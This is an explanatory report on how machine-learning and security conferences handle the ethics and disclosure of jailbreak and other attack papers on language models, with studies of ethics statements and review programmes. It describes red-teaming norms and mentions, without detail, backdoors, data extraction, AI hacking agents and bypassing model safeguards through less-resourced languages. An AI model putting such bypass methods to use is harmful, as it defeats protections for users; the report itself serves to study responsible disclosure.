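ICML still requires impact statements, although NeurIPS has dropped the requirement. Every paper for the 2026 conference needed one in a separate section, outside the page limit. If their work raises only the usual issues of machine-learning research, authors can use a standard text, which says that the work aims to advance the field and may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

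The standard text saves time for someone who has proved a theorem about optimisation, but it is the wrong choice for a jailbreak paper. The procedure does not prevent authors from using it there, though ICML warns that the statement will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper.

ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS Code but leaves out the sentence about disclosure, though it refers readers to the full Code for further discussion. Its example under "privacy and security" concerns personal information. Authors must discuss risks directly associated with their methods but need not discuss every speculative misuse of a general technique. That exception doesn't cover attack papers, because misuse of a jailbreak is a direct risk.

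Under a new ICML policy, the conference publishes the original submission and supplementary files of each accepted paper along with the final version. If an ethics reviewer persuades a team to remove working prompts from an attack paper, readers can still find them in the original. Teams that want to keep such prompts private therefore need to leave them out of everything they upload.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to read and acknowledge a code of ethics but makes the ethics statement optional. It suggests that authors include a statement of up to a page if their paper raises ethical questions, and lists "potentially harmful insights" among the possible topics.

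The code, which ICLR last reviewed in August 2020, tells researchers to disclose a system's problems fully to the "appropriate parties", including anyone who may deploy it. In one way this suits open-weight models better than the NeurIPS sentence, because it covers the businesses that run copies and doesn't depend on the owner having a procedure. But it seems to be written for people describing systems they built, and it doesn't mention embargoes. A researcher who gave every possible deployer full details of an attack would effectively be publishing it.

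ICLR also reviews papers in public. Submissions were due by 16 September 2026. On 29 October, almost six weeks before decisions were due on 9 December, reviews became visible to everyone and any logged-in user could comment. Authors should assume that attackers can read a submission by the time its public discussion opens. A team that wanted to give developers 60 days' warning would have had to report the attack by 30 August, before the submission deadline. Authors can't make a paper private again by withdrawing it, because ICLR keeps papers withdrawn after the deadline public. They can, however, share code with reviewers alone by posting a private link once the discussion opens.

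The ACL conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which expects authors to follow the ACL's code of ethics and fill in a checklist on responsible research. According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the organisers based the checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

Reviewers at NAACL 2021, an ACL conference, flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8%), nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year. The rate may have been higher because NAACL asked reviewers to work through a set of ethics questions before deciding whether to flag a paper. The ethics chairs later removed flags that seemed to be mistakes.

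### The same jailbreak paper at six venues

The table compares these rules with those of two security conferences. ACM CCS follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy.

| Venue | What authors must write | Who examines the ethics | Disclosure before submission? | Main sanction | When review comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Open-science section; ethics section encouraged | Reviewers; ethics committee if flagged | Expected promptly on discovery, under the 2026 guidelines | Rejection | After submission |
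| IEEE S&P 2026 | Ethics section, which can be "None" | Reviewers; ethics committee if flagged | Recommended; required by the deadline for answering reviewers | Rejection | After submission |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist with short justifications | Reviewers; volunteer ethics reviewers if flagged | No date; follow the owner's procedure | Rejection or loss of published status | After submission |
| ICML 2026 | Impact statement; standard text allowed | Reviewers; ethics reviewers if flagged | No explicit rule | Rejection | After submission |
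| ICLR 2027 | Acknowledgement of the code; ethics statement optional | Reviewers, who can raise violations | No date; tell the "appropriate parties" | Rejection at any point | After submission, partly in public |
| ACL Rolling Review | Responsible-research checklist | Reviewers; ethics committee if flagged | No set date | Rejection | After submission |

The invented team's paper should pass the ethics review at any of these conferences, because the team has warned all four developers and withheld its prompts, code and harmful outputs. The scientific review would be harder, since reviewers might doubt a success rate they can't check. USENIX lets the assigned reviewers see the withheld material in confidence, and NeurIPS also tells reviewers to keep submitted code and data confidential. At ICLR the team could share the material through a private link, but at ICML it would have to rely on redacted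 examples.

The conferences would differ more in how they treat a careless version of the paper, whose authors have told no developer about the attack and put every working prompt in an appendix. USENIX would probably reject it if a reviewer noticed these problems. IEEE S&P would let the authors notify developers as late as their response to reviewers. At NeurIPS, an ethics reviewer might recommend contacting the developers and removing the prompts, and the 2021 record suggests that the conference would accept the paper if the authors agreed.

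ICML might accept the same changes, but it would still publish the original appendix. At ICLR the prompts could be public before anyone objected. An ACL reviewer who noticed the problem could send the paper for ethics review, but the ACL checklist, like the one it came from, lets authors describe a risk without reducing it.

Machine-learning conferences therefore depend more on authors making good decisions before they submit. This is tolerable for most papers, but a jailbreak can cause harm before a volunteer reviewer reads the paper.

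### A proposal for confidential review

In May 2026 four Oxford researchers proposed stricter rules for another group of papers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, are concerned with claims that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, or that its safeguards are adequate. Governments may rely on such claims, yet developers often withhold the evidence for them. The proposal would make authors list each claim, say exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

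- **Public** disclosure would be the default. Authors would release their prompts, code and scoring rules.
- **Controlled** disclosure would apply if release created a material risk. A confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, while the public got a summary and the reasons for each redaction.
- **Restricted** disclosure would apply if even confidential review was not feasible. Authors could mention the result as context but could not use it to show that a model was safe to release.

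The rules would take effect over three years. NeurIPS would start with five new checklist questions, then test a panel of five to seven people on at most five papers a year. Panel members would be unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. National institutes or independent evaluators would host the secure reviews. In the third year, accepted papers would carry labels showing how much outsiders could check. Penalties would range from a request for revision to rejection without full review for authors who claimed the controlled level in bad faith.

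Most attack papers argue that a model is unsafe, so they are not the proposal's main target. The proposal would still cover some of them, because it includes any paper that evaluates whether a model gives people dangerous help with biological weapons or can carry out cyberattacks, whatever the result. The rules would probably cover a jailbreak that extracts weapons advice but not one that produces rude replies.

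For the dangerous papers, controlled disclosure would let the panel run the withheld prompts and confirm the success rate, so readers would not have to rely on the authors' own grading. The panel could also check a developer's claim that a new defence stops jailbreaks that nobody outside the company has seen. The requirement to specify the model version and scoring rules would help with ordinary attack papers too. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reported differences between attacks often come from how researchers measure success.

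The proposal would do much less to prevent harm from publication. None of its five questions covers whether the authors told the developer. A team could earn the label "Publicly Reproducible" by publishing every working prompt, while a more careful team would have to justify withholding them. Reviewers could question a team's choice of level, but the panel's stated task is to look for material that authors have kept too secret, not material they should not have released. The panel would also hold a collection of working attacks, so leaks would be a serious risk even with the proposal's access logs and conflict-of-interest rules.

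NeurIPS could adapt the idea to attack papers by also asking authors which developers they warned and when, and why the material they are releasing is safe to make public. Neither question would need a confidential panel, so NeurIPS could add both to next year's checklist.

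## What authors of attack papers report about ethics and disclosure

Published papers are the main public evidence of how researchers handle ethics and disclosure. Three teams have searched them for ethics discussions, and two also counted authors' statements that they had disclosed a flaw. None studied jailbreak papers alone. The closest study examined 80 papers on language-model security and found none whose authors said they had reported an attack to the model's developer.

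### The three samples

Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on language-model security, published at language-technology venues from 2019 to 2024. They found the papers by searching the ACL's online archive for the word "security" together with terms for particular attacks, such as backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and reconstructing private data. They did not search for jailbreaks or prompt injection, and their sample includes papers on defences. They estimate that the sample covers about 35% of the security papers at the main ACL venues.

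*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) studies a neighbouring field, in which researchers build AI agents that break into computer systems instead of attacking the AI models themselves. It covers 16 papers describing 15 tools. Happe and Cito found the papers by following citations of two early papers, one of which they had written. Three of the 16 were their own.

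Sri Ramulu and colleagues took the broadest sample, all 1,154 papers they could collect from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Three researchers coded the first 30 together. Two of them then coded papers independently, comparing their coding after every 30, until they reached 460. One researcher coded each of the remaining 694, and the lead author rechecked a random tenth of the total.

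| | Sample | Discuss ethics | Report disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent and colleagues | 80 papers on language-model security, 2019–2024 | 49% | None |
| Happe and Cito | 15 AI hacking tools | 87% | Not counted |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154 security papers, 2024 | 27% | 22% |

### How many papers discuss ethics

In the table, people who build AI hacking agents appear to think about ethics far more than other security researchers do, mostly because the samples differ. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found no ethics discussion in 839 papers, but most of those papers offered theory, proofs, system designs or ways of detecting flaws, and did not report a specific vulnerability or study people. A researcher has a more obvious reason to mention misuse when building an AI hacking agent than when proving a theorem about encryption.

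The definitions also differ. Happe and Cito counted papers that had either a dedicated ethics section or a paragraph mentioning ethics or possible abuse. One paper they counted had only one sentence on the dual-use problem. Their 87% figure comes from only 15 tools, in a small group of papers linked by citations.

Different counting methods can give different figures for the same papers. Hantke and colleagues searched the 2024 papers from the same four conferences for a list of ethics terms and found at least one in 22.3% of them, five percentage points below the hand count.

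| Conference | Discuss ethics, hand count | Contain ethics terms, keyword count | Mention disclosure | Study human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 143 of 416 (34%) | 28.3% | 118 (28%) | 68 (16%) |
| IEEE S&P | 75 of 269 (28%) | 23.0% | 54 (20%) | 27 (10%) |
| NDSS | 29 of 140 (21%) | 20.7% | 33 (24%) | 6 (4%) |
| ACM CCS | 68 of 329 (21%) | 16.5% | 52 (16%) | 15 (5%) |

The number of human-subjects papers explains more of USENIX's higher figure than better rules do. NDSS also gave authors detailed ethics guidance in 2024, while CCS gave very little, yet the hand count is the same for both. Most human-subjects papers discussed ethics. If all of them did, the share of the remaining papers that discussed ethics would range only from about 17% at CCS and NDSS to 22% at USENIX.

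Of 116 papers with human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. This is the most reliable difference in the data, because the same team coded both groups by the same rules. Ethics boards usually expect researchers who study people to submit an application, and reviewers usually expect their papers to discuss ethics, while most attack papers never go before a board.

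The absence of ethics discussion in 51% of language-model security papers is more troubling than its absence in 73% of security papers, because every paper in the language-model sample concerns an attack or a defence. Lent and colleagues counted a paper among the 51% only if they found no discussion of ethics in it. If a paper had no ethics section, they read its broader-impacts section, conclusion, limitations and introduction, and then searched the whole text for "ethic".

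### How many say they told a developer

Lent and colleagues searched the 80 papers for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company", and found no statement that the authors had coordinated disclosure with anyone. If these authors had reported disclosure as often as the security researchers did, about 18 of the 80 papers would have mentioned it, so chance does not explain the absence.

Their choice of targets is part of the explanation. Many experimented on models they had trained themselves, and so had nobody to warn, or on BERT and RoBERTa, older open-weight models that were no longer state of the art. But some papers described attacks on OpenAI's commercial models and didn't mention disclosure either. Outside the sample, Lent and colleagues point to a 2024 paper in which Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had reported their attack to OpenAI. The difference between the two fields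 is therefore probably real, though smaller than 0% against 22% suggests.

The 22% means that 257 security papers mentioned disclosing a vulnerability, but nobody has published how many had one to disclose, so the rate of disclosure among those papers is unknown. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), the longer version of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' paper, shows that the coders had a label for papers that discussed a vulnerability without describing disclosure, but the results give only the number that did describe it. Security researchers would have an excellent record if 300 papers had found a flaw, but a poor one if 800 had.

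Some papers that mention disclosure don't count as discussing ethics. At NDSS, 33 papers mentioned disclosure but only 29 discussed ethics, so at least four papers that mentioned disclosure were in the "no ethics" group. Adding the two counts, or treating one as part of the other, would give a wrong total.

Happe and Cito discuss disclosure mainly for flaws that the agents find in other people's systems, and they did not count reports to the models' developers. In one case, researchers ran their agent on 50 real websites, found a vulnerability in one and could not reach the site's creator. Happe and Cito recommend reporting such flaws but releasing general-purpose hacking tools openly. If a tool also relies on a jailbreak of the model that runs it, the advice to report flaws covers the jailbreak too, and the team should tell the model's developer.

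Lent and colleagues suggest another reason for the silence about disclosure in their sample. Language researchers get credit for testing many models, but disclosure requires a personal exchange with each developer, which is hard to automate. A team that attacks 25 models has to handle far more correspondence than one that attacks a single product.

They recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For open-weight models, they want authors to make a reasonable effort to alert the model's developer or hosting platform. If the developer is small, they suggest emailing the authors listed on the model's paper or opening an issue on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Email is the better choice for a working jailbreak, since anyone can normally read an issue on a public project.

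### Misuse, code and the reasons for publishing

Lent and colleagues found that 37% of papers mentioned that someone might misuse the work. They did not count how many authors took steps to reduce harm, and this is their nearest measure. Possible misuse came up most often in backdoor papers and least often in papers on adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a model.

Some authors said their work carried no risk. This was more common in papers on defences, whose authors sometimes called misuse unlikely or even impossible. One team that had built a defence disagreed, pointing out that attackers could study the defence to get around it. Their view is sounder, since an attacker who can download a defence can test attacks against it in private.

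Several teams designed their experiments to avoid harm. One planted invented personal details in its training data, so that a successful extraction attack would expose nobody. Another avoided experimenting on systems that people were using. Both precautions took little effort, and counting ethics sections would not capture them.

Researchers who built AI hacking tools usually said why they published. About 60% argued that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI, and 20% said their tool was not yet good enough to be dangerous. About half explained how they had isolated their test environment, which mainly protects their own network rather than the public. Only three papers included guidance on detecting such attacks or repairing the damage.

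The claim that a tool is too weak to do harm deserves particular suspicion. Happe and Cito cite a paper whose results section reports that models using its tool completed attacks in five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded in nine. Its ethics section says the potential harm is limited because the tool has only five exploits. A reviewer who read only that section would underestimate the tool.

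The teams disagreed about releasing code. Ten of the 16 papers released it in full. The CyBench paper, which presents a test of models' hacking skills, argued that others need the code to reproduce and build on the results. Another group withheld its code, saying that security researchers commonly describe a method in general terms without giving the detailed steps. Happe and Cito, who had released their own tools, favour openness.

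Among the 80 language-model papers, 36% had no usable code. Lent and colleagues regard this as a failing, because attackers will make time to rebuild an attack and busy defenders may not. But the figure combines papers that never offered code with papers whose link was broken or whose online folder was empty, so it doesn't show how often teams withheld code because it was dangerous rather than by oversight.

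They advise authors to release code where appropriate and otherwise to explain why not. They also tell authors who withhold code to ask whether they should publish at all. The answer will often be yes, because the method alone can be enough for defenders.

### Attacks in less-resourced languages

English appears in 97% of the 80 papers. The sample covers 22 languages, but Lent and colleagues found only one paper on a truly low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training models. That paper presented an attack in Tibetan.

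Neglect of other languages affects English speakers too. Lent and colleagues cite research in which people bypassed a model's safeguards by using less-resourced languages, and other work suggesting that multilingual models are more vulnerable to some attacks than English-only ones. A developer that tests its safeguards mainly in English may leave a weakness that anyone can exploit.

Testing more languages raises the ethical problem of consent. Security researchers don't normally ask permission to attack software on their own computers, but researchers who work with minority languages increasingly expect to consult the speakers, because outsiders have often treated those languages as raw material. Lent and colleagues want authors to include a wider range of languages, seek consent from the communities concerned, and consider whether publication could put them at risk. They acknowledge that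 speakers may remain exposed to attackers while researchers wait for consent.

No single body can consent on behalf of some six million speakers of Tibetan, so consulting speakers is a more realistic aim. This would be most useful before publication, when they could explain how someone might use the attack against them.

### How researchers say they decide

Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers, from doctoral students to professors, for an average of 48 minutes each. The team recruited them through its own professional networks, and all of them had agreed to talk about ethics, so they are probably more conscientious than researchers in the field generally.

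Interviewees who studied people or tested live systems usually considered ethics while designing the project. Some who did more technical work considered it only when evaluating or writing up their results. By then, a team working on an attack paper may already have sent thousands of queries to someone else's service.

Most interviewees discussed these decisions with co-authors, colleagues or former supervisors, and one who planned to scan large parts of the internet also consulted network operators and lawyers. This works well for people who know experienced researchers. A student whose supervisor has never dealt with a dangerous result has fewer people to ask, and an independent researcher may have none. People in industry can also lack someone to consult. One interviewee said that companies usually have no ethics department, and that their team had obtained board approval only because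 it was working with a university.

Most interviewees weighed harms against benefits, though some also had limits they would not cross, such as misleading participants. Those who looked for vulnerabilities tended to equate ethics with disclosure. Several had an ethics or disclosure section in their standard paper template. Disclosure alone is not enough for jailbreak papers, because a team can tell every developer and still do harm by publishing the prompts.

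Interviewees disagreed about what conferences should do with a study that has already harmed someone. Some would reject it to avoid setting a precedent, while others would publish it so that the field could learn from the mistake. Interviewees largely agreed that a conference should not publish a paper if publishing it would itself cause harm.

### What a count of published text misses

Authors may warn a developer without mentioning it in the paper because they are short of space, bound by a confidentiality agreement, or unaware that anyone would want to know. Lent and colleagues' count of zero covers only stated warnings, so the actual number could be higher. Only developers could supply that number, by disclosing how many reports they receive from researchers who later publish.

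A yes-or-no count also treats very different decisions alike. *ADVERSA*, for example, gives a reason for telling no developer, and readers can dispute that reason. It would still count as "no", the same as a paper whose team never thought about disclosure and so gave no reason.

Counts of published papers miss the projects that researchers abandon. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed several people who had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One had wanted to recreate sophisticated cyberattacks on a university network, and another had rejected proposals to deceive cybercriminals. The interviewers added a direct question about abandoned projects only after the first eleven interviews, so they may have missed some examples. If careful researchers drop the worst ideas, published papers make the field look less ethical than it is.

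Abandoning a project is sometimes the worse choice, however. One interviewee examined companies' questionable marketing claims and decided not to publish the true findings because they would damage the companies. That decision protected the companies at the expense of their customers. A researcher who suppresses a jailbreak to spare a developer embarrassment makes the same mistake.

Counts are also a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. Some of the 315 security papers that discussed ethics said only that the authors had followed unnamed ethical guidelines. Others had no ethics section but explained their choices throughout, including one that left out the brands of the vulnerable devices it had studied. Only 159 papers mentioned balancing or reducing harms, although most interviewees said they thought in those terms. Just 36 named the Menlo Report, though the coders matched something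 in 251 papers to one of its principles.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues suspect that limited space and weak incentives lead authors to leave much of their reasoning out of their papers. Reviewers have the same problem as the coders. One interviewee thought they could judge only whether authors had addressed the ethical issues in writing, not whether the research had been ethical.

The largest gap concerns jailbreak papers. Many of the best-known ones first appeared as preprints, which Lent and colleagues deliberately excluded, and nobody appears to have published a count for jailbreak papers alone in 2026. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, comes closest. It notes that some papers release their code openly, some observe an embargo and some include a disclosure statement, but it gives no numbers. It calls for a more uniform norm without taking a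 position on which practice is right.

To produce a useful count, a researcher would first check whether the developer, a hosting company or a business running the model could have reduced the harm. The researcher would then record whether the authors say they warned those parties, how long before publication, and what reason they give if they didn't. What the authors released would need a separate entry, because they might warn four developers and then post every working prompt.

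## Whether ethics statements change what researchers do

Conferences and funders make researchers write about ethics in the hope that this will affect the research, though it may not. Authors might only add a paragraph they would otherwise have left out, or they might think differently about their work, change the study, or change what they release. Here is how each effect would look for the invented jailbreak team.

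| Effect | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors write something | The paper gains a paragraph on misuse | The text |
| Authors think differently | A student realises that charities may be running the open-weight model | Interviews or surveys, ideally before and after |
| Authors change the study | The team moves its bulk tests from live services to a downloaded copy | Research plans from before and after, compared with those of similar teams that faced no requirement |
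| Authors change the release | The team warns all four developers and withholds its prompts | Developers' records and the released files, with the same comparison |

A paragraph on misuse can inform readers, but only changing the study or how it is released protects anyone from the attack. Most research on ethics requirements measures what researchers write and think. It also covers machine learning or software development in general, and nobody appears to have studied how the requirements affect attack papers specifically.

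### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS required a separate broader-impact statement in every paper for only one year. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers published that year. The statements averaged 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, whose contributors included people who worked mainly on ethical questions.

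The NeurIPS requirement got most researchers to write a statement. Only 185 papers (10%) effectively took the opt-out offered for theoretical work. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers, so three-quarters of theory papers included a statement they could probably have omitted. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast the statements with earlier research, which found that influential machine-learning papers hardly ever considered benefits or harms to society.

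It is harder to say how many authors admitted to a possible harm. Ashurst and colleagues searched for synonyms of "negative" and found at least one in 80% of statements, compared with 90% for synonyms of "positive" and 37% for synonyms of "limitation". They call this a crude proxy. The statements were short but averaged 3.6 "negative" words, which suggests that the search also picked up many ordinary words. The word "malicious" occurred 113 times, so at most 6% of statements contained it, though authors can describe misuse in other words.

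Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted their contents by topic.

| Topic | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Employment and productivity | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

These figures don't measure how often authors named harms, because "privacy" covers both methods that protect privacy and methods that threaten it. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements named a harm, but they found that some authors listed only benefits and others described benefits at length before ending with a brief warning.

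The statements also varied in how specific they were. One team worked through the consequences of its method for parole decisions, while others named a broad field such as psychology without explaining how their work would affect it. About 64% of statements mentioned who might be affected, but often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might arrive, usually in terms as vague as "immediate" or "long-term". In 21% of statements, authors suggested ways to make AI use safer or more effective. In 24%, they said who should act on their recommendations, sometimes themselves but often practitioners, companies or policymakers.

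One excuse in the sample would also suit a jailbreak paper. A team working on three-dimensional models of people wrote that its method improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one, and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. Like the claim that an attack is already public, this may be true of each paper even if fifty such papers together would make misuse easier.

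Some of the weaknesses came from the instructions. Authors disagreed about whether to discuss all effects, only new ones, or only those likely within months. Some followed the template's short prompts point by point. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that NeurIPS had given authors little incentive to do more than the minimum.

### What happened when the statement became optional

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Repeating the 2020 counts on later papers would allow a useful comparison, but nobody appears to have done so. Part of the difficulty, as Ashurst and colleagues predicted, is that authors may now discuss harms anywhere in a paper, so researchers can't just extract one section and count its words.

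Evidence from AI music research suggests that many authors skip an optional ethics statement. Some conferences in the field offer an optional page for ethics, and others offer no space at all. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers underused the statements and often failed to engage with the ethics of their work when they did write one. It recommends a compulsory extra page, due a week before the paper, and good examples in the call for papers. It also criticises the NeurIPS checklist as long, tedious and likely to persuade researchers that ethics is just bureaucracy.

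A researcher interviewed in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) said that required ethics sections can be "performative". The same researcher said that a short statement might be acceptable because a harmless study may need only one line. However, a reader can't tell from that line alone whether the study was harmless.

### How authors approached the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers online, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement. About 84% had written it with no help from anyone but their co-authors. More than 75% believed the statements had not affected which papers were accepted, and nearly 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them.

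Some respondents said that the thought process was the most valuable part. Others were contemptuous, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey gives some evidence that writing a statement can make people think, but it doesn't show how often. The sample is small, and people who answer an online survey about ethics statements probably have stronger feelings about them than most. Two hours might be plenty of time to write a statement for a paper that proves a theorem, but it would be very little for one that presents a universal jailbreak.

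Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies in the summer of 2023 for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*. Sixteen said they started thinking about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was close. By then they could have changed little except what they released.

All but two of the 25 researchers confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of participants. A researcher who makes this mistake could sincerely answer every ethics question without considering who might misuse the results. Many also thought that their company's product teams should deal with any harm. They had some reason to think so, since product teams often didn't tell them how they would use the research. But a researcher who publishes a jailbreak has no product team to deal with the harm, and the people who use the jailbreak may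 be criminals.

One computational biologist could think of only one harm their work might cause, which was helping someone build biological weapons. They saw no need to worry, because such weapons are hard to build and the government would notice. But while going through a draft questionnaire with the interviewer, they identified ways the work could be misused by accident and agreed that these were worth recording. A virtual reality researcher changed their mind in the same way. Specific questions asked in person seem to have worked better than a blank space under the heading "impact".

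Researchers who thought of a possible harm did not always act on it. A junior researcher working on a face-swapping algorithm worried about misuse, especially by people under 18, but kept quiet to avoid being a "buzz killer" when the manager was excited about the project. Another participant's team was uncomfortable releasing a computer-vision system that treated gender as binary, and felt pressure from a product manager to release it quickly. A better questionnaire wouldn't have helped much in either case, because the researchers had already seen the problem.

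Deng and colleagues then developed an impact-assessment template with the 25 researchers and 16 specialists, and 15 research interns tried it for a week. The interns reported whether it was usable and whether it had helped them identify who might be affected, so the trial tested the template's effect on their thinking. All 15 used the template, so there was no comparison group, and a week is too short to follow a project to its release.

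### An experiment with a code of ethics

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment on software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that also sponsors the CCS security conference, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 students and 105 professionals.

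McNamara and colleagues asked participants to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations drawn largely from real disputes. The situations involved topics such as collecting users' data, honesty towards customers and the responsibility to report a problem.

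The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result for students held when McNamara and colleagues left out those who had barely looked at the code. They had assigned people at random, so the comparison was not skewed by more ethical people choosing to read it.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the situation about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code of ethics chose the more popular action, compared with 59% of those who didn't. With a sample of 105, that difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that general reminder. And people reported what they would do in an imaginary job, where they risked nothing by doing the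 right thing.

An unplanned result is more encouraging. Nineteen students recognised that one situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of them said they would write the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases may influence them more than a code of ethics does. But the study did not control which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

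### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is the best-documented attempt to change AI research before it begins. Its lever is money, because a university institute that funds AI research does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process:

1. Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then state the principles that researchers in their field should follow and the design decisions that put those principles into practice.
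2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors from different fields read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. The panel clears projects that raise little concern. It asks the other teams to respond, and they work out a plan with the panel's chairs by email or in a meeting.
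5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel began requiring them to explain what they would do about it. Conferences whose checklists cover only whether a paper discusses harm could benefit from the same rule.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 smaller ones, and it eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the smaller projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had missed. Misuse appeared in ten of the 35 applicants' statements and in panellists' comments on eight projects.

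Nobody counted how many projects changed, but Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and heard back from 23. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. The figure was 67% among those whom the panel had asked for a response. In interviews with 16 researchers, four named a concrete change, and two of those four described major changes. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy. Six others were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five reported no change, and one said the panel's advice had come too late because the data already existed.

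This is better evidence than a count of paragraphs, and it is the only study here in which researchers describe redesigning real projects. But the 58% does not show that the review caused changes in 58% of projects, because an engineer who would have added privacy protections anyway may credit the panel for them. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review, so they could not tell how many would have made the changes anyway. They also surveyed people only afterwards, so they had no record of earlier attitudes.

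The sample may also be unusual, since a few researchers had applied to this programme because it included an ethics review. Twelve of the 35 smaller projects did not answer the survey, so if the 58% is treated as a share of projects, the figure for all 35 could be between about 38% and 72%. "Influenced" could also cover changes as large as a new research question or as small as a new sentence.

Two cases show how different the results could be. A team developing a way to detect stress at work promised to explain its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Bernstein and colleagues wrote too early to know whether the team kept that promise. Another team, which was building models to interpret satellite images, argued that authoritarian states already had the data they needed for mass surveillance. Panellists objected that naming a possible misuse did nothing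 to prevent it and suggested further steps, but they cleared the project without asking for a reply.

The programme has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants, and members of the review wrote to the US National Science Foundation about more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. They found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the institute's projects. In one, researchers planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While using the examples in the statement form, they realised that their tool could help someone design poisons, and they promised to monitor how people used it. After the panel encouraged them to do more, they consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, then returned for further advice. The form seems to have changed their thinking and their plans, but the letter includes no comparison with unreviewed projects.

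Stanford HAI argues that a compulsory review avoids self-selection because it covers every applicant, not just the conscientious ones. This is true within the programme, but researchers who dislike the review can apply for money elsewhere, and many attack studies need no special grant. The hypothetical team found its jailbreak during other work, so reviewers of its original proposal would not have anticipated it. The yearly progress check in the Stanford design would probably come too late.

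### Changes between one submission and the next

Comparing two versions of the same paper can avoid some of the problems of self-report. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at NeurIPS 2024 that did this. Authors could volunteer to have OpenAI's GPT-4 examine their paper and checklist before submission. They used the assistant 234 times, and in the follow-up survey 70% said they would change their paper or checklist as a result.

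Authors submitted 40 papers to the assistant at least twice. In 39 of them, they rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. In 22, they changed at least one yes-or-no answer.

Few of the changes authors made or planned concerned ethics. Three authors changed their answer on whether the paper discussed its effects on society from "not applicable" to "yes". Of the 35 survey responses that described a planned change, 14 promised fuller justifications in the checklist and six promised more detail about experiments, data or computing. Ethics was not among the common themes. The three changed answers show at most that some authors added a discussion of impact to their papers, not that they changed their research. Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused even the changes they observed.

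The assistant was also least reliable on the question about the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Its scores for that question varied about as much across repeated readings of the same paper as between different papers, while its repeated scores on every other question were more consistent. In a separate test, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could get higher scores by having an AI rewrite their justifications, including with invented claims. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might do better, but it might still be unable to check whether a team had really warned a developer.

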